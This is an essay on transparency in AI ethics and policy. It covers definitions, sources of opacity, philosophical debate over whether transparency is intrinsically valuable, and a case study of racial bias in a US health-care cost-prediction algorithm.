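# Transparency in AI ethics and policy: what it means, why it matters and what to require

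## What does transparency mean when it is asked of AI?

In AI ethics and policy, transparency means that some audience has relevant, understandable information about an AI system for some purpose. Opacity is the lack of transparency. The systems include programs that score loan applications and chatbots that answer customers. The information can range from the fact that a machine is involved to the full calculation behind a single score.

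Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace a steady rise in the use of the word "transparency" in academic journals from the 1990s onward, when anti-corruption campaigners took it up and a series of financial crises made it a catchword in economic debate. In those contexts, it meant a way to hold officials to account and reduce fraud. Writers of AI guidelines adopted the word in the late 2010s and broadened its meaning considerably.

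### What the guidelines asked for

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents in which companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups set out principles for ethical AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle; justice and fairness came next, with 68. But how common transparency appears to be depends partly on which terms are counted as transparency. The reviewers grouped eight labels under that heading, including explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another review of guidelines, counted "transparency, openness" in 15 documents and, as a separate category, "explainability, interpretability" in 10.

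The 73 documents differed on what should be disclosed, so two organisations could both commit to transparency and owe the public entirely different things. Some documents called for developers to publish source code. Others called for organisations to disclose that they were using AI, how they used data, what evidence supported the use of AI, what the system's limits were, who was responsible for it, or how much money was going into it. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve the technology, some cited legal reasons or trust, and a few cited democracy. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits to achieve transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

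In its influential 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements. It called for traceable data, explanations suited to the listener, and for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, object that the group never defined transparency, the term meant to unite these demands. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, still describe transparency in AI-supported decisions as "widely required but poorly defined".

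### Two older uses that pull apart

Some of the confusion is older than the guidelines. Turilli and Floridi (2009) point out in *The ethics of information transparency* that different disciplines use "transparency" in nearly opposite senses. In business ethics and information ethics, it means that information is visible. For example, a bank reveals the principles behind its investments, and customers can use them to choose a bank. In computing, a process is transparent when the user does not notice it, as when a mobile phone switches from one mast to the next during a call. Turilli and Floridi also hold that transparency is not itself an ethical principle but can support or damage ethical principles.

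Andrada and colleagues distinguish seeing into a system from seeing through it. A driver who follows a satellite navigator without thinking about it sees through the device to the road. To see into it, the driver would have to know how it picked the route. Each is possible without the other. Someone can understand exactly how a broken device works and still be unable to use it, and most people are fluent with devices whose workings they could not explain.

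With AI, the two aims can conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) describes how the airline Aer Lingus used a bot to handle customers' first messages on Twitter. The bot asked for booking references and flight numbers before a human took over, and disclosed that it was a bot only if asked directly. An engineer might call that handover transparent, but the European guidelines recommend against it in the name of transparency. Guidelines and laws on AI nearly always use "transparency" to mean visibility.

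### Where opacity comes from

Information can fail to reach people for several reasons. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, build on a division that the scholar Jenna Burrell drew in 2016. Opacity may come from deliberate secrecy, from the audience's lack of technical expertise, or from the way machine-learning systems calculate, which does not match the way people reason. (Machine learning is the method by which a computer works out its own rules from a large collection of examples.)

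Some systems are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a table, adding points for a steady job and subtracting them for each missed payment. Applicants could easily follow the table, but the lender does not show it to them. The remedy is disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that organisations usually defend such secrecy by claiming that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people "game" the system, for example by winning loans they do not deserve. These claims are sometimes true, but secrecy can also hide bias or careless design, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should accept them at face value. Disclosure also does not require publication, since the lender could show the table to an inspector and keep it from competitors.

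A system can also be opaque because people lack the expertise to understand it. Imagine a city that publishes the complete source code of the program that calculates housing benefit. The city hides nothing, and the program only applies rules that officials wrote down, but a claimant who cannot read code is no better off. A plain-language account, some education, or an expert who reads the code on the claimant's behalf would help. Larsson and colleagues are wary of relying too much on education because it can shift the work of scrutiny onto individuals, who must then inform themselves about every system they meet, when an authority might be better placed to do it.

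Complexity can make an AI system opaque even when nothing is secret and there are enough experts. Suppose an e-mail provider's spam filter, which has learned from millions of messages, discards a job offer. The provider's engineers have the code and the data and can read both, but they may still be unable to give a reason that a person would recognise as one. Walmsley explains why by comparing machine learning with older software. When people write the rules, someone can inspect the code and work out what the program will do. In machine learning, people supply the data, and the computer works out the rules and keeps adjusting them as more data comes in. The remedies are technical. Engineers can build a simpler model or use a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards. They can also test the filter on many messages to see what it tends to discard.

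A remedy for one kind of opacity does little for another. A course in statistics would not give anyone access to what the lender keeps secret. The housing program does not need a new explanation technique, since its rules are already available to anyone who can read them. Publishing the spam filter's code would reveal little about why the job offer was lost, because the filter's behaviour comes from what it learned. Larsson and Heintz make the same point about unfair outcomes, which they say tend to arise from the interplay of data and algorithm and are very unlikely to be found by reviewing the code.

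Real systems are often opaque for more than one reason. COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend, belongs to a company that treats the calculation as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of it would remain opaque if the company published it. Cofone and Strandburg think that people overstate technical opacity and that complexity is a poor reason for secrecy. Even when nobody can follow a model's calculation, its owner can still release the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates.

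### Disclosure, openness, interpretability, explainability

Several neighbouring words turn up in guidelines as if they were synonyms for transparency. The lender's scoring system shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The act of releasing information | The lender posts its points table, or sends it to a regulator |
| Openness | Standing access, usually for anyone, to code, data or the model itself | Anyone may download the scoring program and run it |
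| Interpretability | The property of a model simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output | An applicant can add up the points by hand |
| Explainability | The degree to which people can get the reasons why a system produced an output | The lender can tell an applicant that two missed payments sank the application |
| Transparency | A state in which an audience has relevant, understandable information for its purpose | The applicant knows enough to spot a mistake in the record |

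Disclosure does not guarantee transparency. Turilli and Floridi use the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Investors could read its published financial data and learn nothing true about its finances. Too much information can do damage as well as too little. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can be open for anyone to download, but nobody can follow by eye how its billions of numbers produce a sentence. The points table in the drawer, conversely, is perfectly interpretable, but nobody outside the company has seen it.

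Explainability is the most loosely used of these terms. Engineers can make a system explainable by choosing an interpretable model from the start, or by keeping a complicated model and adding a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output that a separate method produces. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a research survey, found that definitions of explainability differ on where the need for it arises, why anyone provides it, to whom, what it includes and how it reaches the reader. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for research into a model's internal workings, a broader meaning than the one in the table, and adds "visibility" for telling people that AI is present at all. Readers who see any of these words in a policy document should check which meaning the author intends.

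Larsson and Heintz treat explainability as narrower than transparency and more closely tied to the model. For example, a company that scores applicants could give each one a good explanation of their score and still refuse to reveal where it bought the data or whether anyone had checked the system for discrimination.

### Outward and functional transparency

Walmsley sorts the many demands for transparency into two kinds. What he calls outward transparency concerns the relations between an AI system and the people and institutions around it, such as developers, users and the media. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings.

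Walmsley describes several forms of outward transparency. Developers can be open about their purposes and values, including why they built the system and how they profit from it. Developers and journalists can describe honestly what the system can do. As a counterexample, he cites a 2019 *New Scientist* tweet announcing that AI simulations had made it possible to predict the future. Organisations can also tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which Aer Lingus failed to do.

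Functional transparency can mean two things, as the risk-scoring program COMPAS shows. COMPAS bases its score on answers to 137 standard questions, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how often the person has moved house in the past year. A prisoner seeking parole might ask why their answers produced the score they received. Walmsley calls the answer to that "token" functional transparency. The prisoner might also ask how the program weighs housing against education or family in general, which is "type" functional transparency. Someone who knows the general weights and the prisoner's answers can work out the individual score. But an official might see that a few very high answers drove one score and still lack a complete account of how the program treats everyone else.

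Walmsley thinks outward transparency is fairly easy to achieve because it takes little more than honesty, while functional transparency is often hard and sometimes impossible for systems that learn from large data sets. That is broadly right, although honesty about a system's limits depends on somebody having measured them. Some cases fall between his two categories. Journalists found racial disparities in COMPAS scores by comparing the scores with what people went on to do. They learned something about how the system behaves in general without seeing how it calculates the scores.

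### A word that carries approval

Transparency is a metaphor, and Larsson and Heintz argue that the metaphor affects the debate. In everyday speech, people describe knowing as seeing when they see the point, ask for clarity or shed light on a problem. Because knowledge seems good, transparency sounds good before anyone has specified what it involves. Opposite images, such as being "in the dark" or the "black box", sound bad. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale did much to popularise the phrase "black box" with a 2015 book. Larsson and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, who places transparency in a "group of good concepts" alongside human rights and democracy.

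The approval implied by the word "transparency" makes it harder to raise ordinary objections. Turilli and Floridi point out that easier access to medical records may help life-saving research and also expose patients to fraud. Calling that access "transparent" does not settle whether to allow it. The implied approval also makes the word useful to anyone who wants to avoid stricter rules. Larsson and Heintz cite a study of American data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which concluded that transparency measures in that industry risked creating only "an illusion of reform". Larsson and Heintz show that transparency is used as a metaphor and argue that this affects how people think about regulation, but they do not measure its effect on any decision.

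### Who wants to know

Brännström and colleagues studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and their example illustrates how the audiences for transparency differ. A rejected candidate is a decision subject, the person the decision is about, and asks why the application failed. A recruiter is a professional user, like a judge with a risk score or a doctor with an AI diagnosis, and asks how the tool produced its scores. An auditor, like a regulator, checks systems on behalf of others and asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. The public may never deal with the tool but has an interest in whether the municipality makes good decisions with it.

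The groups overlap. Cofone and Strandburg, who also count commercial competitors as an audience, note that competitors and decision subjects are members of the public too, so whatever an organisation publishes for citizens also reaches its rivals and applicants who hope to game the system. The ISO standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts information about an AI system by its relevance to the objectives of different stakeholders. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) proposes that, when a system affects citizens, the information should also connect to their lives and leave them able to act on it.

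A survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that current transparency practice serves people who build AI or work on AI policy better than it serves users. It covered 250 users of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), 94 people who build such systems or products, and 56 who work on AI policy. The groups largely agreed about what transparency should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy, but disagreed about whether they were getting it. Among the builders, 53% thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, as did 49% of the policy people, compared with 28% of the users. The policy group's figure is the least reliable, because the group was small and the researchers recruited it mainly through personal contacts. The survey also leaves out an important audience, people affected by AI tools that others use. A rejected job candidate may not know that a tool was involved,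 whereas the users surveyed had chosen to use one and could see it.

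## Is transparency valuable in itself or only for what it makes possible?

A rejected job candidate wants information in order to contest the decision, and an auditor wants it in order to check for discrimination. If transparency matters only because it serves purposes like these, it has instrumental value, as money does. If it would still matter when it served none of them, it also has intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2004) describes as the value that something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". The distinction matters when transparency does not serve its purpose or something else serves it better, because giving up transparency would then be a loss only if it has intrinsic value.

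### Turilli and Floridi's argument

Turilli and Floridi argue that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself, because it can be ethically neutral. In one of their examples, a computer's operating system tells users that new e-mail has arrived or that an upgrade is available, simply to make the computer usable. In another, economists discuss how much a central bank should reveal by asking whether disclosure makes monetary policy more efficient. Turilli and Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" because it becomes ethically important only when the disclosed information affects an ethical principle.

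Some ethical principles can be followed only if people have the relevant information. Turilli and Floridi call this dependence, and their examples are accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent. In 2001, for example, Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow out, and drivers could protect themselves only once they knew of the danger. Likewise, a patient who does not know the risks of an operation cannot really agree to them.

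Other principles, such as privacy, anonymity, freedom of expression and copyright, restrict who may see, use, store or pass on information. Turilli and Floridi call this relation regulation. Transparency can conflict with these principles, but it can also support them by showing people what the restrictions are. A consent form, for example, tells patients who will have access to their records. A company that lets customers browse the web anonymously has to explain how it handles their data, because otherwise they cannot tell whether anything still links their names to what they do online.

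Disclosure is harmful when the information is false, incomplete or excessive. If a company describes only some of what it does with personal data, customers may feel safer than they are, and nobody will hold the company to account for the rest. Turilli and Floridi therefore reject both full disclosure and complete secrecy as general policies. Organisations have to weigh the likely consequences case by case.

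They also want organisations to disclose how they produced the information they release. A reader who sees a statistic without its method cannot tell whether the people who compiled it were accurate or fair. Suppose a lender announces that it approves men and women at equal rates. The announcement means little until the lender reveals which applications it counted, and whether it left out those its software rejected before any human saw them.

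### Does the conclusion follow?

The neutral cases show that transparency is not always ethically important, but it may still be valuable for its own sake under certain conditions. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) discusses the claim that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. On that view, a torturer's enjoyment of his victim's pain has no value, but a virtuous person's pleasure can still be good for its own sake. Similarly, transparency might have no value in an upgrade notice but be valuable for its own sake when a court sentences someone.

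Whether such a conditional good counts as intrinsic depends on the definition. Hurka describes a strict view on which a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on its own properties, not on its relations to other things. The test is to imagine a universe containing only that thing and ask whether it would be good. Transparency would almost certainly fail, because it exists only in relation to an audience and a purpose. Hurka prefers a looser view that allows intrinsic value to depend on relations, but adds that the choice makes no substantive difference, since anyone can restate a claim made under one definition under the other.

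Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse the contrast between things good as ends and things good as means with the contrast between things good unconditionally and things good only under certain conditions. Once the two are separated, something can be good as an end but only under certain conditions. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) takes up the same possibility. Defenders of this possibility often cite objects such as Abraham Lincoln's pen or a dress of Lady Diana's, which seem worth valuing for their own sake because of their history. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that these objects cannot have value as ends. If Tucker is right, the defenders need other examples, but Turilli and Floridi's inference still needs the further premise that whatever is valuable in itself is valuable everywhere.

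The harmful cases do not settle the question either. Liberty is a value even though people can use it to do terrible things. Some of the cases are also not really cases of transparency. Turilli and Floridi define information as true, so by their definition Enron's false accounts conveyed none. Partial or excessive disclosure also often leaves people without relevant, understandable information. In the remaining cases, such as exposed medical records, clear and accurate information hurts someone. These cases show that transparency can conflict with privacy, but things that are valuable in themselves often conflict.

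Still, this reply shows only that transparency could have conditional intrinsic value. Anyone who thinks it does has to say what the conditions are. If they are exactly the situations in which transparency serves safety, consent or accountability, the simpler explanation is that it is valuable only as a tool.

One way to test whether transparency is valuable in itself is to compare cases that differ in transparency but not in its benefits. Imagine that two lenders refuse the same application for the same good reason, but only one tells the applicant what it was. The applicant doesn't want to appeal or reapply, and forgets the matter within a week. Many people will feel that the lender who gave the reason acted better, but they may be valuing something that usually comes with transparency, such as respect, rather than transparency itself.

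### Can an unexplained decision dehumanise?

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) accepts that explanations help to bring about fairness, trust, accountability and good governance, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. Colaner offers three independent arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, which lead to different goods.

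An argument from participation might start from the idea that people should take part in decisions about their lives. Someone who receives only a score cannot dispute the reasoning behind it or point out a fact that it missed. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), which reports on workshops in four countries about how people see AI decisions, quotes an American participant: "You need the explanation to make the appeal." But an explanation would not give the person any part in the decision if it came when the decision was final and nobody was willing to hear a reply. In this argument, explanation matters because it is one of several things that make it possible for people to have a say.

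The argument from knowledge looks more promising, since many philosophers have counted knowledge among the things that are good in themselves. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) follow the philosopher Peter Lipton in holding that the intrinsic good of explanation is understanding. Their example is a diagnosis that allows no treatment and gives little idea of how the illness will develop. Understanding what is wrong may still matter to the patient. An unexplained refusal or dismissal can trouble people in a similar way, even when the decision was correct, because they cannot make sense of what happened to them.

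The example is limited evidence, because patients may value a diagnosis for its benefits, such as relief or the end of a long search. According to Hurka, many writers hold that the most valuable knowledge covers a wide range of things and explains many other facts, as a law of physics does. Knowing that a loan was refused because of two missed payments is narrow by comparison, although the applicant may care about it more than about any law of physics. Even if knowledge is valuable in itself, transparency is only a means to it, because an applicant who never opens the letter learns nothing from the information made available.

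Lombrozo's *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* reviews cognitive science research which suggests that looking for explanations helps people discover theories they can later use for prediction and control. It also discusses why explanations might nevertheless feel intrinsically valuable. If people want explanations even when they have no use for them, it may be because wanting them is a useful habit. This does not show that understanding lacks intrinsic value, but it weakens any argument that rests mainly on the feeling that it has some.

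Actualisation usually means the development of a person's capacities. An argument based on it might hold that people who follow instructions they cannot understand stop exercising their own judgement. A German participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* worried that knowledge about illness would be lost if people had only the system and no explanations. This worry seems reasonable for doctors who work with a diagnostic program for years, but weaker for a patient who encounters it once. In both cases, the good at stake is human skill and judgement.

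Each argument therefore traces the value of transparency to some other good. A defender of intrinsic value can reply that transparency may be part of these goods rather than merely a means to them, as thanking someone is part of being grateful to them. Similarly, giving people the reasons for a serious decision about them may be part of treating them with respect. I think this is the most plausible version of the intrinsic case. If giving reasons is part of respect, no other measure can fully replace it, which does not follow from a purely instrumental account.

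That version also applies to only some kinds of transparency. A judge who explains a sentence to the defendant may be showing respect, but a company that files its error rates with a regulator is not showing respect to anyone in particular. The filing is valuable only for what it allows the regulator to do.

### Explanation and reciprocity

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, approach the question through duties. They argue that whenever one person has a right to some treatment, someone else has a duty to provide it. Following Korsgaard's reading of Kant, they hold that such a duty binds people only if both sides recognise its authority. In their example, a small business owner who asks a bank to judge a loan application on merit alone must accept that the bank employee could make the same demand if they changed places. On this view, moral duties require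 people who can share reasons with each other and could, at least in thought, swap roles.

Brand and Nannini think an AI system cannot swap roles in this way, because it does not justify its conduct by moral norms as people do and does not share human vulnerabilities such as mortality. The duty to the applicant therefore stays with the bank employee who uses the system. But if the employee approves a recommendation without knowing what supports it, the only reason they can offer is that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini think such an employee has stopped acting as an agent and become an instrument of the system. An explanation lets the employee compare the grounds for the recommendation with their own principles, and then adopt or reject those grounds.

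Brand and Nannini call the value of explainable AI "instrumental", though this might look like an argument for intrinsic value. That value depends on whether explanations help people understand and engage with a decision. Brand elsewhere describes explainable AI as a means of preserving meaningful human control. Human agency and the relationship between the employee and the applicant are the goods that matter for their own sake.

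The argument supports explanations for the employee more directly than for the applicant. An employee could understand a recommendation perfectly, endorse it for good reasons and then send the applicant a one-line refusal. To extend the argument to the applicant, Brand and Nannini have to rely on the requirement that both sides share reasons. An employee without an explanation also probably still has some reason to follow a recommendation. If the bank has tested the system on thousands of past loans and found it more accurate than its staff, that record is a reason, although it is not specific to this applicant. Explanations can also protect agency only if they describe the system truthfully and people understand them. Brand and Nannini acknowledge that studies have found explanations do not necessarily improve users' understanding.

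### A right to know

Many people would say that those affected by a decision have a right to know the reasons for it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) describes the general idea behind calls for transparency as the belief that people are entitled to explanations of what algorithms decide. It also reports a common objection, that human officials and bureaucracies can be just as mysterious as software. The right to know survives this objection, but it must cover human decisions too, so a loan applicant entitled to reasons from a program would also be entitled to them from a bank manager.

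Having a right to something does not make it intrinsically valuable. The right to a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, and few people value the secrecy for its own sake. However, a right does change what its holder has to prove. Voters do not have to show that anyone would have threatened them, and a person with a right to reasons would not have to show that the reasons would be useful.

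Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* named several interests that a right to know would protect. Some wanted explanations so they could find errors, expose discrimination or learn how to improve a credit score. Others saw an explanation as a sign of respect or goodwill, and some simply preferred to have one. These answers show that people don't think of explanations only as tools, but not whether they are right.

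Whether an explanation shows respect also depends on how and why someone gives it. Ordish and colleagues mention the cynical possibility that an organisation explains a decision mainly to meet a legal requirement, without trying to make anyone understand. A page of standard phrases written for that reason discloses some information but shows no respect for the people reading it. If an explanation loses its value when it no longer shows respect, people probably valued the respect.

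### A duty that can be outweighed

Someone can accept that transparency is only a means and still hold that people have a duty to provide it. One such account builds on W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who thought that people have several basic duties, including to keep promises, do good, be just and avoid harm. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty opposes it. The philosopher Robert Audi later linked Ross's list to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and added a duty not to lie.

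A duty of transparency follows from several of these duties together. Sharing knowledge usually does people good, and keeping it from them can be unjust. The duty not to lie means the information must be true. People who take on public power arguably make an implicit promise to be open about how they use it. On this account, knowledge is good in itself, and transparency is valuable because it helps people acquire it.

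Other considerations can outweigh the duty to be open. Suppose a journalist asks a police force what could cause its number-plate cameras to miss a car. The police have a duty to be open about the cameras, but they may refuse to answer because the information could help criminals escape and the journalist comes to no harm without it. A defendant who asks what information went into their risk score has a much stronger claim. They may need the answer to challenge the score, and an unfair score could lengthen their time in prison. Audi's rule for such conflicts is to prefer the option that avoids treating people merely as means, which favours disclosure in the defendant's case.

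The police still have a duty to the journalist when they refuse to answer. They must give the public a reason for the secrecy and release whatever they safely can, such as how often the cameras misread a plate. They may also have to let independent experts examine the system in private. If the weakness became widely known among criminals, the reason for secrecy would no longer hold, and the police would have to answer the journalist.

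On this account, transparency can be the subject of an ethical principle even if it is not valuable in itself. Doctors, for example, have a duty to keep accurate records, although the records matter only because of what people use them for. Turilli and Floridi may therefore be right about the value of transparency but wrong to deny that it is an ethical principle.

The account is less helpful when people disagree about how much weight each duty should have. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer could both accept every duty on the list and still reach opposite conclusions about the cameras. A defender could add that proper transparency is always good because it reveals only what people ought to reveal, but this would not make transparency special, since any tool is always good if people use it only when they should.

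### Explainability as a means only

Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, go further in the instrumental direction. They challenge the assumption that good AI is explainable AI, and the stronger assumption that only explainable AI is good. They argue that explanations are not always useful, appropriate or wanted, so explainability is a means to certain ends and not a value in itself. As it stands, this argument has the same gap as Turilli and Floridi's, since something that is not always valuable could still be valuable for its own sake under some conditions. The paper's more important point is that people who hold an instrumental view have to say what an explanation is for, and then examine whether it serves that purpose.

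A companion piece, *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024), sorts the usual purposes of explanations into three groups. Developers want explanations to find faults and improve a system. Companies want to satisfy users, for example by explaining why a robot behaved oddly. Lawmakers and ethicists want to uphold values and legal requirements, for example by giving rejected loan applicants the reasons so that they can contest the decision. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A list of the numbers inside a model might help an engineer find a fault, but it would not help a loan applicant.

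The piece also argues that anyone who calls for explanations should be able to say when an explanation is ethically obligatory, when it helps a particular person and for what purpose, and, given those answers, what makes it a good one. It rejects any permanent division of algorithms or decisions into those that need explaining and those that do not, because the need depends on the setting in which people use the system. A program that suggests treatments might need no explanation when a specialist uses it as a reminder, but a full one when a hospital uses it to decide who gets a scarce drug.

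### Who has to justify themselves

In practice, the dispute is largely about who must give reasons. If transparency is only a tool, it seems natural to expect the person asking for information to name a purpose and show that disclosure would serve it. If transparency is valuable in itself, or is a standing duty, whoever withholds the information must explain why.

The instrumental view also depends more on empirical evidence. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) points out that transparency has no instrumental value where it cannot improve anyone's conduct, and that people may reasonably doubt its value if evidence of better outcomes is hard to find. This is less of a problem for the view that democratic self-government itself requires publicity.

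Suppose a regulator finds that explaining loan refusals does not help applicants correct mistakes, but that an automatic second review of every refusal corrects many. Someone who values explanations only for what they make possible should be willing to replace them with the review. Some philosophers argue similarly that, for AI in general, showing that a decision is correct matters more than explaining how the system reached it. But if giving reasons is part of respecting people, the applicant should still hear why the lender refused, even though the review is welcome.

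But even if transparency is valuable only for what it makes possible, it often makes sense to require lenders to disclose information by default and to argue for any exceptions. Applicants often cannot show that information would be useful until they have seen it. A person whose credit file contains someone else's missed payments cannot prove the error if the lender will not disclose what it relied on. The lender has the file and can usually reveal the relevant part easily.

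The arguments for intrinsic value show, at most, that people owe one another reasons for serious decisions, and that giving those reasons is part of respect or agency. They do not show that transparency in general is good for its own sake. A court, employer or benefits office that wants to withhold its reasons from the person it has judged should therefore have to justify doing so. Someone who wants an e-mail provider to publish every detail of its spam filter cannot rely on these arguments, and should have to explain what the details are for.

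## How does the question being asked decide what must be shown?

A demand for transparency is incomplete until it specifies who needs to know what, and why. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines an object (X) as transparent to an audience (A) for a purpose (P) when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and is sufficient for P. Under this definition, whether a hospital's software is transparent depends on the audience and the purpose. The object can be the software itself, its training data, the company that sells it or the hospital's procedure for acting on the results.

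The definition describes a state of affairs, not anyone's conduct. When Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, the public learned about the National Security Agency's secret programmes. The programmes became more transparent even though the agency had not been open. Hayes and colleagues use the term "moral transparency" only when the purpose is to judge how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

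### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's medical costs in the following year, which stood in for medical need. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

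The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Yet Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. Both findings can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors are among the likely reasons. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

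The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation, not a working algorithm. To simulate closing the racial gap in health, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target made a large difference, but a much smaller one than the simulation might suggest.

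Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reported that the manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on its own records of nearly 3.7 million patients, with 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that the researchers cut the bias by 84% when they retrained an algorithm on data about patients' health.

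### What fails when a condition is missing

Hayes and colleagues call information available if it exists at all. To find the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues had to link scores to race, diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. If a hospital keeps the scores but does not record race, nobody can check whether Black patients are sicker than other patients with the same score, even if the hospital is willing to help. The bias arose even though the algorithm did not use race, and it would have stayed hidden if the records had also left race out. Hayes and colleagues think that someone should ideally produce the information needed to answer a question if it does not exist, and that for some purposes this may be a duty.

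Information can also exist without being accessible to the people who need it. Most widely used algorithms are proprietary, so outside researchers can often document a disparity but only guess at its cause. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and that eight large insurers declined to comment. A patient could not have learned from the study whether their own hospital used the program. Hayes and colleagues add that information must be easy to find. A fact in a footnote that no web search brings up is barely accessible.

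Whether information is understandable depends partly on the audience. Suppose the hospital sends a patient the full list of billing codes and the weight the algorithm gives each one. The list is understandable in principle, since a statistician could follow it, but most patients could not. One sentence explaining that the program predicts what their care will cost, not how ill they are, would help them more. Doctors might need that sentence too, since they could naturally read a "risk score" as a measure of illness.

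Information is relevant if it answers the audience's question. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That evaluation could be true, clear and easy to find, but still not help someone who wanted to know whether the algorithm identified the sickest patients. Relevance is the easiest of the four conditions to miss, because a good answer to a different question looks like transparency.

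Information can meet all four conditions and still not be sufficient. A doctor who knows that the score predicts cost has reason to be cautious, but does not know how much to correct the score for a particular patient. Sufficiency also limits what an organisation has to reveal. Hayes and colleagues do not think everyone should be able to get an answer to every question. To verify that an algorithm does no disproportionate harm, it may be enough to give a reliable auditor access to confidential data.

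### Who asks what

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven definitions of transparency that researchers and policymakers use. For example, people concerned with reproducibility want enough detail to repeat a system's results, while people concerned with fairness want to know how it treats different groups. Most of the apparent disagreement between these definitions disappears once each one specifies its object, audience and purpose. The care-management algorithm shows how much these three can differ for a single system.

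| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did the hospital not offer me a place, and what can I do about it? | The part the score played, the main facts behind it, and the name of someone who can review the case |
| Doctor | Does this patient need the programme more than the score suggests? | A plain statement that the score predicts cost, together with the patient's diagnoses and test results |
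| Discrimination auditor | Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | Scores linked to race and health records for thousands of patients |
| Hospital buyer | Will this program find the patients our care programme can help most? | The prediction target, results on the hospital's own patients, and a comparison with other targets |
| Regulator | Does the same problem occur at other hospitals, and who has to correct it? | Comparable test results from many hospitals, and a record of who chose the target and why |

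Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* suggests that patients may also want to know whether a hospital shares their data with AI developers. It also points out that a hospital can use the same diagnostic model to make a diagnosis independently or only to flag disagreement with a doctor, and that patients may be more comfortable with one use than the other. Patients could not learn which use applied to them from a description of the model alone.

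The doctors in the study received contextual information from patients' records but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been about 18.3% if enrolment had depended only on the score, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

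This result also matters to a hospital buyer. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that the developer, Optum, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. That may be true of some hospitals, but a buyer would need to know whether the other information corrects the scores, which it mostly did not do at the hospital in the study.

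### Why the calculation would not settle the matter

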